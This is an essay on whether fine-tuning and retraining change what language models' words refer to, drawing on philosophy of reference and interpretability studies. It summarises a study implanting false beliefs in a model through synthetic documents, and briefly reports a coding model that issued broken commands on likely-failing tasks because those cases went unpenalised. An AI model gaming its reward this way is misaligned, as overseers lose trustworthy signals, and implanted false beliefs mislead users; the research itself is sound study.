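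They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. They think that depends on whether a model belongs to a speech community, and that the main evidence that it does is its fairly normal use of language. They imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for exchanging messages. If Izzy learned to write normal messages about Peano, most people would accept that he was referring to Peano, although he is as cut off from the world as a model is. But Izzy is human, and a critic could say that we accept this because we assume he has a mind.

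Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that chatbots could share human concepts but that pure language models could not. On his view, what a system represents depends on its function. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to continue text, so it needed information about words and didn't need to represent rashes. A medical chatbot does need to represent them, because its job is to find out what is wrong with the patient. Such a chatbot can acquire human concepts by deference, which for Butlin requires only that it be disposed to adjust its use of a word to match how experts or the community use it. If it calls a marker-pen drawing on someone's skin a "tattoo", and changes its use of the word when the user corrects it, it has the concept of a tattoo through deference to human users. Most models that the public uses today have had further training to carry out tasks, so his argument about chatbots arguably applies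 to them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that Luke has intentions and no model does. In one of their examples, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see what it is, but most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention must have helped to settle what "bat" meant. Intentions also settle which variety of English a person is speaking. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English, but in British English it can be about a car's luggage space.

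Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even the implicit intentions that a child has. Many tokens are not meaningful units of language. "Bat" enters the network as the same list of numbers in both senses, and the same kind of network can learn from protein data or brain scans, so nothing inside it marks its input as language. They conclude that a model's outputs mean no more than the ants' trail does. Readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by treating the text as if a competent speaker had written it, and this works well enough for people to learn from chatbots.

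Koch has a good reply for the externalists. Kripke said that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it as others do, in order to exclude people who hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to a pet aardvark. A model's design already excludes such cases, because pretraining makes the model use words as they are used in its training text. So the connection to earlier speakers can survive without any intention.

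Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that this explains at most why a model's outputs are in English, not which kind of bat a particular output is about. But the surrounding words often determine which kind is meant. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that models learn to represent words in ways that depend on context, so the network can process "bat" differently in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. This difference is not an intention, and sceptics will say that lists of numbers are open to many interpretations too. However, anotherpanacea points out in *Denotation Without Answerability* that a description of a human brain in terms of firing neurons would not mention intentions either, and people have them.

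The dispute continues. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial, and Koch has since defended it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that the names a model produces are links in human chains of communication, but allows that the model's outputs can be true or false. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

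If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, no model can undergo a slow switch, because its words have no content that could change. Retraining could still mislead people. If a model's outputs began to follow Canadian usage, a British reader who still took "boot" to mean part of a car would draw false conclusions from them.

### Which community does a model belong to?

If models' words do refer, a switch requires a move from one community to another, and a model's community is harder to identify than Biff's. Biff learns words from the people he talks to, and the same people correct him. When he moves to Britain, a new group of people takes over all these roles. But different groups teach a model its words, talk to it and correct it.

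The people who wrote the training text supply nearly all the uses the model learns from. They include British and American writers, doctors and patients, and people who have been dead for a century. None of them corrects the model, so its closest equivalent to the doctor who corrects Burge's patient is the raters, who do correct it. But they see only a small sample of outputs, few of which can depend on the meaning of "chicory". An organisation that deploys the model decides what it is for and may fine-tune it on its own documents. The model often accepts corrections from users, but these are lost when the chat ends unless a developer trains on the conversation.

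Mandelkern and Linzen agree with a reviewer's suggestion that models belong to many speech communities at once. They add that this might make the reference of a model's words highly indeterminate, as it does on a smaller scale for people. For most words, the people who wrote the training text have the best claim to determine the reference, because the other groups never deal with those words in particular. An employer or its users have a stronger claim when a term comes up in their work every day.

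These groups can also change independently. The same weights may serve a hospital in Leeds and a grocer in Ohio on the same afternoon. If users were the community that mattered, the reference of the model's words could change thousands of times an hour, which is too fast to count as slow switching.

A community's usage can also move towards the model's. *Technohybridism* (2026) discusses how a community's practices change once people read and reuse what models write. If British food writers let a model that follows American usage draft their recipes, "chicory" might eventually take on its American meaning in Britain.

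### What each theory predicts after retraining

Burge's imaginary community, where "arthritis" covers a broader category of disease, is a useful test. Suppose a hospital there takes a general model, trained on text that uses the word as we do, and fine-tunes it on the hospital's notes. Does the model's word "arthritis" now apply to the broader category?

According to causal-historical theories, a word's reference depends on where the model's uses of it come from. In Kripke's version, only an intention to use the word differently could change its reference, and Koch assumes that models have no intentions. But the hospital's notes have their own history, which leads back to the broader category, and Kripke's theory doesn't explain how to weigh one history against the other.

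Evans's theory does better because it makes reference depend on the dominant source of a speaker's information. Koch suggests that in a model this information could be the stored statistics about which words occur around a name. "Arthritis" would then switch gradually, as the hospital's notes became the main source of what the model has stored about it. Nobody has said how to measure each source's share. There may also be no dominant source, a problem Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise with the name "Muhammad", which millions of people share.

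On a deference-based theory, what a model's word refers to depends on whose usage the model is disposed to follow. By Butlin's test, the fine-tuned model defers to the hospital's doctors, so its word applies to the broader category. But the general model would probably have accepted the same corrections before fine-tuning, so the theory may imply that the switch happens as soon as the hospital starts using the model, or even anew in each conversation. Jackman's objection about travellers is stronger here, because if a model accepts correction from almost anyone, its deference is weak evidence of which community it belongs to. Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, argue that speakers can share contents without deference, in which case causal history would be left to determine what the word refers to.

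On function-based theories, what a model's internal states represent depends on the job training has given them. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting the next token is a purely linguistic job, but that raters who reward truthful answers make success depend on how the world is. On this view, the kind of retraining matters more than the amount. If the hospital rewards the model for diagnoses that its doctors confirm, the word acquires the broader content, but it may not if the hospital only trains the model to predict the text of its notes. Butlin holds that only the uses that shaped a system can settle what it represents, so deploying the general model without retraining it would not change the word's content.

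On interpretation-based theories, a speaker's words have whatever contents make the best sense of everything the speaker does with them. Among those writing about models, Rhee (2026) comes close to this view in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. Rhee points out that we cannot inspect what other people have in mind, and that we judge what they refer to by how they distinguish cases, accept corrections, explain relations and carry on a conversation. On such a view, the hospital's model has switched once its answers about thighs, joints and treatments fit the broader category better than they fit ours. An outsider could test for this, which is an advantage. But what Burge's patient said about his thigh before he saw his doctor also fitted the broader category better, and Burge holds that the patient was nevertheless thinking about arthritis.

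### Encoding, use and reference

Retraining can change how a network encodes a word internally, how the model uses the word in its outputs, and what the word refers to. Each change can occur without the others, but they usually occur together, which makes it easy to treat evidence of one as evidence of another.

An engineer can easily change a network's encoding alone. If they swap the positions of two units within a layer and move all their connections with them, the network computes exactly the same outputs as before. The pattern of activity for "chicory" changes because two of its numbers have swapped places, but the word doesn't gain a new meaning. Researchers have measured much more complicated changes of encoding during further training, and these also raise the question of whether any meanings have changed.

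A model's use of a word can change while the network stays the same. Developers can set a model's "temperature", which determines how random the choice of each token is. At a high temperature, the model will more often get facts about chicory wrong. But the activity inside the network is the same for any given input, and the word has the same history, so the model's outputs about chicory are just less accurate.

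We can construct a case where only reference changes by adapting one that Hattiangadi and Schoubye use against the idea that models are sensitive to whether text is intelligible. They imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts were otherwise the same as ours, a model trained on them would plausibly end up with the same weights as our model and produce the same outputs. Now suppose that a developer replaces a model trained on Earth's texts from 1750 with one trained on Twin Earth's, which are the same word for word. The two models have the same weights and produce the same outputs, but on a causal-historical theory the old model's word "water" refers to H2O and the new model's refers to XYZ.

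This case is Twin Earth with two models in place of Oscar and his duplicate, and people who object to Twin Earth will object to it too. An interpretation-based theory that relies only on behaviour would not distinguish between the two models. Even externalists should expect such pure cases to be rare, because people who use a word for a different plant or disease usually write different things about it, and a model trained on their text learns those differences.

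Gradual retraining makes the case less clear. If the developer kept training the original model on Twin Earth's texts, the training would not push the weights in any consistent direction, because the texts contain no new patterns. A defender of Evans's theory could say that XYZ slowly becomes the main source of the model's information about "water". A critic could reply that if the texts leave the weights unchanged, they have not become the source of any information in them.

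Some philosophers would reject the distinction between use and reference for many words. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill's view that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. If so, a large enough change in how a model relates "arthritis" to other words would itself be a change of meaning. But that change would not depend on the model's surroundings, so it would be closer to the internalist's account of Burge's patient than to a slow switch.

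### Chicory in a model that has read both

Biff knew only the American use of "chicory" when he arrived in Britain, but a general model's pretraining data normally includes both the American and British uses. It contains American recipes in which the word means *Cichorium endivia*, British recipes in which it means *Cichorium intybus*, and probably a few articles warning cooks about the difference.

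Suppose a British supermarket fine-tunes such a model on its recipes, and afterwards the model treats chicory as *Cichorium intybus* unless something in the prompt suggests otherwise. This may only be a change in which of two familiar senses the model selects by default, although it looks like a slow switch. Cai and colleagues' British listeners adjusted to an American accent in much the same way, and nobody would say that their concepts switched. Rhee notes that models can already distinguish Paris, France from Paris, Texas.

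The supermarket could check by giving the model an obviously American prompt, such as a shopping list from an Ohio grocer, and asking for the plant's Latin name. If the model still answers *Cichorium endivia*, it has kept both uses and only the default has changed. If it now gives the British answer, it has lost the American use. That would be the closest parallel to conceptual replacement, although the model might just have become worse at recognising American contexts.

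The model may also never have distinguished the two plants. Few recipes give Latin names, and many sentences about chicory fit either plant, so pretraining might have produced a single pattern of use that mixes the two. Evans would probably have said that the word then referred to neither plant. In that case, fine-tuning on British recipes would not cause a switch, because it would give "chicory" a definite reference for the first time.

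A word whose new use is absent from the pretraining text is a better candidate for a switch. The agency whose social workers count slightly different cases as neglect may never have published its definition. If so, a model fine-tuned on its case files would have to learn the agency's use from them, rather than select a use it had already learned. It could do this even if no sentence in the files contrasted the two uses. Even then, the concept might be the same, as it might be for the social worker who changed agencies.

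### The planets before and after 2006

In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet must orbit the Sun, be massive enough to be round and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. A model trained only on earlier texts would output that there are nine planets, and after enough training on later texts it would output that there are eight. Its use of "planet" would have changed, but it is less clear whether the word would now stand for a different category or the model would only have new information about the old one.

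The astronomers' word "planet" raises the same problem. In 2006 they voted to adopt a definition that excluded Pluto; they had not just discovered that Pluto was unlike what they had thought the year before. This suggests that "Pluto is a planet" was true in 2000 and that "planet" has since come to mean something narrower. But one reason for the new definition was that astronomers had found many other icy bodies in the same region, and one can argue that the word had always been meant for a real kind of object to which Pluto never belonged. Pluto would then be like the whales that people once called fish. Jackman is interested in whether later usage can settle what earlier speakers meant. If it can, the vote may have helped to make the older textbooks wrong.

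If a model inherits its reference from the people who wrote its training text, whatever happened to the astronomers' word also happened to the model's, and there is no further fact to find by examining the model. Asking it whether the old textbooks were mistaken would not help much either. A person's answer would be some evidence of which kind of deference was involved, but a model is likely to repeat whichever account is more common in its training text, so its answer would mainly be evidence of what those writers thought.

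The change in "planet" is a poor example of a slow switch because the later texts discuss it. A model trained on them can usually state that Pluto was a planet under the old usage but isn't under the new one. The senator who stopped using "monitor" for warships was in much the same position.

In *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, Allen and Groth (2025) tried to separate language models' disagreements about facts from their disagreements about what words mean. They gave nine models from 2023 and 2024 a set of 250 statements sampled from Wikidata, a public database of facts, each with the summary of a related Wikipedia article. The models rejected about a quarter of the statements on average. Another model then read their explanations and classed about 40% of these rejections as disagreements over meaning. For example, one model rejected the statement that chocolate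 is "made from" sugar, on the grounds that sugar is only added to it.

The same method could compare a model's answers about Pluto before and after retraining. But Allen and Groth did not have people check the classifications, and they warn that some of the apparent disagreements over meaning may be ordinary errors. A test based on explanations would also miss the cases most like Biff's, in which a word's meaning has changed but the model's explanation doesn't mention the change.

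## What does further training do to a model's concepts?

Besides reading a model's explanations, researchers can study what retraining has done to it by comparing its internal activity before and after training, or by setting tasks that depend on how it uses a word without asking what the word means. Most of this work concerns grammar, photographs or invented facts, so applying it to slow switching takes some inference.

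### How a crosscoder compares two models

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers commonly assume that each pattern the model has learned to detect, such as a plural noun or a request for something dangerous, adds its own combination of numbers to this list. They call the pattern a feature and the combination its direction. The longer the direction, the more the feature affects the activations.

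A crosscoder is a small additional network for finding which features several versions of a model share and which belong to only one of them. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to compare the base version of Google's Gemma 2 2B, which had only been through pretraining, with the chat model that Google made from it.

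1. The researchers run the same text through both models and record the activations at the same layer. For each token, this gives 2,304 numbers per model.
2. An encoder converts the two lists into a single list of 73,728 feature strengths, of which only about 100 are above zero for a typical token.
3. Two decoders, one for each model, try to rebuild the original activations from this single list. Each decoder has its own direction for every feature.
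4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoders to make the rebuilt activations as accurate as possible while keeping few features active.
5. The researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two directions. If the base model's direction has almost no length, the feature contributes nothing to the base model's activations and seems to belong to the chat model alone.

The comparison in step 5 uses this score, where the double bars stand for the length of a direction:

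$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_{\text{base}} \rVert)}\right)$$

A feature with the same length in both models scores 0.5, and one with zero length in the base model scores 1. Minder and colleagues counted features scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared and those scoring above 0.9 as chat-only.

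### Fine-tuning mostly reuses old features

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder the original way and found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. But that method penalises long directions, which can shrink the base model's direction for a feature to nothing even when the base model makes some use of the feature. It can also split one shared feature into two, one for each model. The researchers therefore measured how much of the base model's activations each supposedly chat-only feature could explain, and found that about two-thirds were substantially present in the base model too. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and doesn't penalise length. It produced 134 chat-only features, one of which failed the same check, and 62,373 shared ones.

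Most of the 134 features related to being a chatbot. One was active on questions about the model's own emotions, another when the user had stated something false, and several on requests that the chat model refuses. About 40% of the 134 were active mainly on the tokens that mark the start or end of a conversation turn.

Fine-tuning on a specialist field added even less. The researchers used the improved crosscoder to compare the Gemma chat model with Meditron3, a version of it trained further on medicine, and found no features unique to the medical model. A more sensitive check found 13 that were nearly absent from the original model, compared with 301 for chat training.

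Meditron3 may still use medical words differently from the original, because a network can use old features in new circumstances. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different text. Their original crosscoder also produced 109 pairs of nearly identical directions, one from each model, and about 60% of them were active mainly on different text. In such cases the two models seem to encode a concept the same way but use it differently.

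After fine-tuning on the imaginary hospital's notes, the model could activate its existing feature for arthritis on descriptions of sore thighs as well as sore joints. Its features would look the same whether or not the word "arthritis" had changed its reference. If the word now refers to the broader category, applying it to sore thighs is correct, but if it still refers to arthritis, the model is making the same mistake as Burge's patient.

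Crosscoders also miss a good deal. When the researchers replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoder's version of the chat model's activations, they removed only 59% of the difference between the two models' predictions over whole responses. So the medical training may have changed something that the crosscoder did not capture.

### Features that appear and vanish during pretraining

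A crosscoder can also compare copies of one model that its developers saved at different points in pretraining. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut did this in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) with Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, three openly available models with about a billion weights each. They tested whether each copy preferred the verb that agreed with its subject, as in "the women are" rather than "the women is". For each feature, they estimated how much this preference would weaken if they switched the feature off. They then worked out how the feature's importance was divided among the copies.

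Some of their results for Pythia show how differently features can develop. The columns give the number of tokens each copy had trained on.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| The singular noun "woman" | 55% | 10% | 34% |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 2% | 68% | 30% |
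| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0% | 18% | 82% |

The early copies relied more on features for particular words and word endings, and the later ones on features for whole grammatical categories. A feature can also become less important and then more important again, as the one for "woman" did.

Pythia's accuracy on verb agreement rose from chance, about 50%, to over 90% in the first 4 billion tokens of training and then levelled off. Its features kept changing for the remaining 282 billion. In OLMo, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations were still changing at 3 trillion. This is representational drift, a change in the internal activity a network uses to encode something. Someone who looked only at the activations might wrongly conclude that the models were still learning verb agreement.

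Most of these features concern grammar, where it makes little sense to ask about reference. The feature closest to a word's meaning is in BLOOM, a model trained on many languages. It was active on words for a boss in several of them, including "chief", Spanish *jefe* and Portuguese *chefe*. Bayazit and colleagues found that features for a single language often merged into features shared by several, especially among languages with the Latin alphabet. If a network used one feature for English "prune" and French *prune*, that would suggest it processed the two words alike, as the bilingual Olivia does, but the words would still apply to different things.

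### Forgetting an earlier task

A network that learns a new task often gets worse at an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If conceptual replacement happens in models, it may work in a similar way. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) explain forgetting by what happens to the directions of individual features. Further training can turn a direction or change its length. As a result, a feature may overlap with others or fade, and either makes it harder for later layers to pick out. They measure this with a quantity called allocated capacity:

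$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the sum covers every feature in the layer, including $i$ itself. Suppose a layer has two features, with directions of length 1 at right angles. Each has a capacity of 1. If training turns one towards the other until they are 60 degrees apart, both capacities fall to 0.8. If the first feature then shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5.

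A model can also forget without losing capacity. If a feature's direction changes but later layers still read along the old direction, the information remains in the network but those layers read it incorrectly. Adjusting them could then restore the lost performance.

Masip and colleagues worked out the consequences in a simplified model with known features. Training on a new task doesn't change an old feature that the task never activates, although weight decay, a common technique that gradually shrinks unused weights, can still make the feature fade. The damage is greatest when the new task activates the same features but links them to different answers. Consistent with this, forgetting in the simulations was much worse when five successive tasks activated the same features but depended on different ones than when each task had its own features.

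By this reasoning, a model should have difficulty keeping the old use of a word when further training redefines it. The hospital's notes activate nearly all the features that general medical text does, such as those for pain, swelling and age, but they support a different conclusion about what to call the condition. Training on notes about something unrelated, such as parking permits, should do less damage to the old use of "arthritis".

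The researchers also tested a Vision Transformer, a real network that classifies images. They trained it on small photographs of ten kinds of thing, two kinds at a time, and its accuracy on each pair fell as it learned later ones. Overlap between features increased little. To test whether misreading caused the drop in accuracy, they rebuilt the final classifier to fit the features' new directions. This restored accuracy on the first pair but hardly helped with the others, so fading seemed to be the main cause. They call these results preliminary, and a large language model may not forget a word in the same way.

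A network that no longer recognises cats has become worse at its task, and there is no reason to say that its output "cat" now refers to something else. A language model that stops using "chicory" in the American way may likewise have just forgotten that use. A test has to rule out such forgetting to show that the British use has replaced the American one.

### Giving a label something to refer to

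The clearest example of fine-tuning that connects a word to a thing uses a label with no earlier meaning. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave five well-known cities labels such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those of 2026, on statements of how far and in which direction each labelled city lay from other places, such as that City 50337 was 16,900 km from Sydney. No statement identified City 50337 as Paris, and all the known places were at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not infer the answer from a nearby place.

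The researchers trained ten copies of the model, each on 25,225 statements, or 5,045 per city. On distances it hadn't seen, the model was wrong by 283 km on average. It could also answer kinds of questions that weren't in its training, such as which country City 50337 is in or what people eat there. Its answers were consistently better than a baseline that controlled for guessing, though the researchers describe the ability as unreliable. The model could do this without seeing the distances in its prompt, while a model without the fine-tuning essentially failed even with up to 200 of the statements in its prompt.

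So fine-tuning can do more than teach a model to repeat sentences. Here it connected a new label to much of what the model had already learned about Paris, and the model used that knowledge to answer questions about food.

Whether the label refers to Paris is a separate question. On a causal-historical theory, it refers to Paris because the researchers chose Paris and calculated the distances from its position. On that theory, it would have referred to Paris even if the training had worked badly and the model had answered that City 50337 was in Belgium. (Brussels is only about 265 km from Paris, less than the average error.) On an interpretation-based theory, a model that consistently described Brussels when using the label would be referring to Brussels. The actual experiment doesn't help decide between these theories, because both imply that the model is referring to Paris when it answers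 correctly.

It also isn't a slow switch, because "City 50337" had no earlier use that could be lost. It is more like Biff hearing the word "chicory" for the first time.

### Implanting a false belief

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) changed what a model outputs about familiar things. They tried to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, usually one at a time. Some were plausible (a particular golfer turned down a move to a new league in 2022), and others were absurd to anyone who knows the subject (gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square).

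Their most successful method was fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents. Another model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other texts that presupposed the false claim, and the researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this method with writing the claim into the model's instructions and with AlphaEdit, which changes single facts by editing the weights directly.

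They then tested how deeply the model held the false beliefs. One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another model judged whether the answers fitted the false claim or the true one. Both synthetic documents and instructions affected answers to these indirect questions, but AlphaEdit mostly failed to.

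The researchers told the model, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked it to rely on common sense. They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The model often abandoned beliefs from instructions but usually kept those from synthetic documents, and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Its internal activity for beliefs from synthetic documents also resembled its activity for true statements, except when the claim contradicted basic knowledge. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were brittle. A model taught the false law of gravity used it in physics problems but could identify it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

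In most of these cases, nothing suggests that any word changed its meaning. The model's word "cake" still applied to cakes, but the model gave a false temperature for baking them. The effect on its estimates of maintenance costs supports this reading. Hotter ovens would wear out sooner, so the training had changed the model's beliefs about bakeries in general.

A change in a word's meaning should leave a different pattern. Suppose the supermarket's model used "chicory" for a plant with curly green leaves before fine-tuning, and now uses it for one with pale, tightly packed leaves. We could describe each plant without naming it and ask how it grows, what it tastes like and how to cook it. If the answers are the same as before training and only sentences containing "chicory" have changed, the model uses the word differently but has kept its beliefs about the plants. If it now gives wrong answers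 about the curly-leaved plant however we describe it, the training has changed its beliefs about that plant.

This test concerns use, but reference may also depend on who wrote the documents, as it did for the two models trained on identical texts from Earth and Twin Earth. If Slocum and colleagues had ordered 40,000 texts about arthritis in the thigh, intending them to be false, Burge would say the retrained model had false beliefs about arthritis. If doctors in his imaginary community had written the same texts about their own patients, he could say the model's beliefs were true.

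### Changes that stay in one context

A new use may also appear in some kinds of prompt and not in others, as the false law of gravity did. The supermarket's model could easily end up using "chicory" in the British way when writing recipes and in the American way when answering questions about gardening.

Such a model has kept its old use, so its behaviour fits conceptual addition better than replacement. A test made only of recipes would wrongly suggest that the British use had taken over, and a test made only of gardening questions would wrongly suggest that the training had done nothing. In early versions of Slocum and colleagues' method, by contrast, the model tended to bring up the implanted claim even in answer to unrelated questions. This continued until they mixed in ordinary web pages and put a special marker at the start of each synthetic document. How far a change spreads therefore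 depends partly on training details unrelated to the word's meaning.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models improve at this, their written reasoning may become a less complete guide to which use of a word they are relying on.

### An experiment to tell replacement from addition

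The city task could become a test of slow switching if a second group used the same label for a different place. Suppose two freight companies both use the label "City 50337" in their records, Alder for Paris and Birch for Rome, about 1,100 km away. Each record includes the company's name and the distance from City 50337 to some other city. No record identifies City 50337 or mentions both companies.

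The researchers would train an open-weight model on about 5,000 of Alder's records and check that its answers about City 50337 fit Paris. They would then continue training it on Birch's records alone, saving a copy at regular intervals. Finally, they would ask every copy about the city's country, language and food, using prompts that include Alder's name, Birch's name or neither.

If Birch's use has replaced Alder's, the model's answers will fit Rome even when the prompt names Alder. If the model has learned Birch's use and kept Alder's, its answers will fit Paris when the prompt names Alder and Rome when it names Birch. Prompts that name neither company show only which use has become the default. The answers might also mix the two cities whichever company is named, for example by describing French food in an Italian city. That would resemble the confusion in which, according to Evans, a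 name stops referring to either of its bearers.

The experiment needs a control for forgetting. Alder's records could include another label that Birch never uses, such as "City 61204" for Lagos. If later copies can no longer locate City 61204 either, the model has forgotten Alder's records in general, and the loss of Paris is not evidence that Birch's use replaced Alder's. The researchers should also train one copy on Birch records that leave out City 50337, to see whether Alder's use of that label fades even without a competing use.

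Even a copy that answers "Italy" under Alder's name may retain something of the old use. The researchers could give it a few of Alder's records again, count how many it needs before it answers "France", and compare that number with the count for a model trained only on Birch's records. If the first model needs far fewer, the old use had survived in some form, perhaps because the old features were still there but later layers had been using them wrongly. A crosscoder could help locate those features, and switching them off would show whether the answers depended on them. But a crosscoder can't tell a new feature from an old one in a new role, so the researchers would still need the behavioural tests to establish replacement or addition.

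The most informative variation would be to mix some of Alder's records into the second round of training, say none, 1% or 10%. The share corresponds to how often Biff telephones his mother. Addition should become more likely as the share rises, because the training then reinforces both uses, whereas with none it does nothing to preserve the old one. The researchers could also remove the companies' names from all the records. A prompt could then no longer indicate whose use was meant, so a jumble or a full replacement would be more likely.

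The researchers would have written every record, so they would know the label's whole history, which nobody knows for "chicory". They could count the records from each company and see whether the model's answers changed when Birch became the main source, as a follower of Evans might predict. A follower of Kripke could accept all the results and still say that the label refers to Paris under Alder's name, and that a model which answers "Italy" is wrong about where Paris is.

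## How often are deployed models retrained, and does retraining switch their concepts?

In the freight experiment, the model's training and its community change together, but in deployed models they often change separately. A model with fixed weights can gain thousands of new users in a day, and a developer can retrain a model every few hours on feedback from its existing users. We therefore can't count switches by counting retrainings, just as we couldn't use the number of migrants to work out how many words they switch.

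### Weights that stay fixed

The weights of leading models normally don't change after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from early 2026, explains that telling a chatbot it has done well doesn't change its weights. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should stop this "train-then-fix" practice wherever a system still receives feedback after release. But they accept that most providers of language models train on fixed datasets and release a new model every few months.

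Companies have reasons to be cautious about continually training deployed models. Training on new material can damage what a model learned earlier, and a model that learned from every user would also learn from malicious ones. Transformer reports computer scientist Yejin Choi's warning that the results of safety tests done before release may no longer hold for a model that keeps learning. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups whose main business is getting deployed systems to improve with use. It predicts that stored notes and revised instructions will spread first, because people can inspect and undo them more easily than changes to weights.

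A frozen model is a poor candidate for a slow switch. Biff's stay in Britain could change what he meant by "chicory" because each purchase and conversation added to his dealings with the British plant. A frozen model accumulates nothing like this, and can write recipes for a British supermarket for a year without its weights changing. Time alone makes no difference either. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* that a model's computation can pause for any length of time between two tokens without affecting the output.

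On a deference-based theory, the word might follow the supermarket's usage without retraining, but even then the change would come on the first day rather than build up over the year.

### Models that learn from their users

Cursor, which makes a code editor, is the clearest exception. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company retrains the model on records of which suggestions people accept. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release an updated version and collect the data for the next update.

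They explain the training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so the training favours showing a suggestion only if programmers would accept it more than a quarter of the time. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

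In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues use a similar method for Composer, Cursor's model for completing whole programming tasks. In each cycle, they collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, convert users' reactions into rewards, adjust all the weights, test the new version and release it if it is no worse. A cycle takes about five hours, so at that pace Composer would go through about 1,750 versions in a year.

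Even 1,750 updates need not move a model into a new community, because the programmers who react to this afternoon's version are largely the ones who reacted to this morning's. Likewise, Biff would not come to mean the British plant no matter how many five-hour periods he spent in Ohio.

Feedback of this kind is also a poor way to teach a new meaning. Users react only to what Composer produces, so it can't be rewarded for using a word in a way it never does. The side effects Jackson and colleagues describe were changes of habit, unrelated to what a word applies to. At one point Composer issued broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the engineers were discarding those cases instead of penalising them. At another, it avoided risky edits by asking the user questions.

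The programmers' own usage can change too. Behdin and colleagues mention that software libraries evolve, and a new version may keep a function's name but change what the function does. A model that learns from its users could follow these changes. This resembles doctors gradually widening the definition of a disease, except that library maintainers usually publish notes about such changes.

A switch becomes more plausible if a developer retrains a model on feedback from a single organisation. Jackson and colleagues are exploring ways to tailor Composer like this. Suppose most firms define an "active user" as anyone who has logged in during the past 30 days, but one firm uses seven days. Its programmers reject code that uses the longer period, and the developer retrains the model on their reactions for months. The term comes up every day, the two meanings are easy to confuse, and the feedback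 depends on which customers the firm counts as active. On a function-based theory, "active user" in the model's outputs could well come to have the firm's meaning.

However, the firm's code probably contains its definition of an active user, and a coding model usually receives the relevant code with each request, so the model could follow the definition without having learned it. To find out whether the model had learned the definition in training, the firm would have to ask it for a count of active users without showing it any of the firm's code.

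Some research systems update a model's weights using what it reads. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues) describes a method that extracts general lessons from records of a model's interactions, then trains the model to behave without those lessons in its prompt as it would with them. The improved model produces better records, which yield further lessons for the next round. In tests on text-based games, accuracy rose from round to round. If a company used this method on its own records, a definition that began as a note in the prompt could become part of how the model uses the word everywhere.

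Google's Titans design combines a frozen main model with a small memory network that updates its own weights during use, according to Transformer. If one person used such a memory for years, it would learn from that person alone. An unusual use of a word could then become established with nobody else to correct it.

### Training for one field or firm

Domain fine-tuning changes the community a model learns from much more than further feedback from the same users does. Composer is also an example of this. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor's engineers started with Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model, and continued its pretraining on a large collection of code before training it on programming tasks. Google lets Vertex AI customers fine-tune its Gemini models. Gradient Flow lists law, financial services and healthcare among the fields where startups offer systems that learn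 from specialist work, though many of these systems store notes instead of updating the model's weights.

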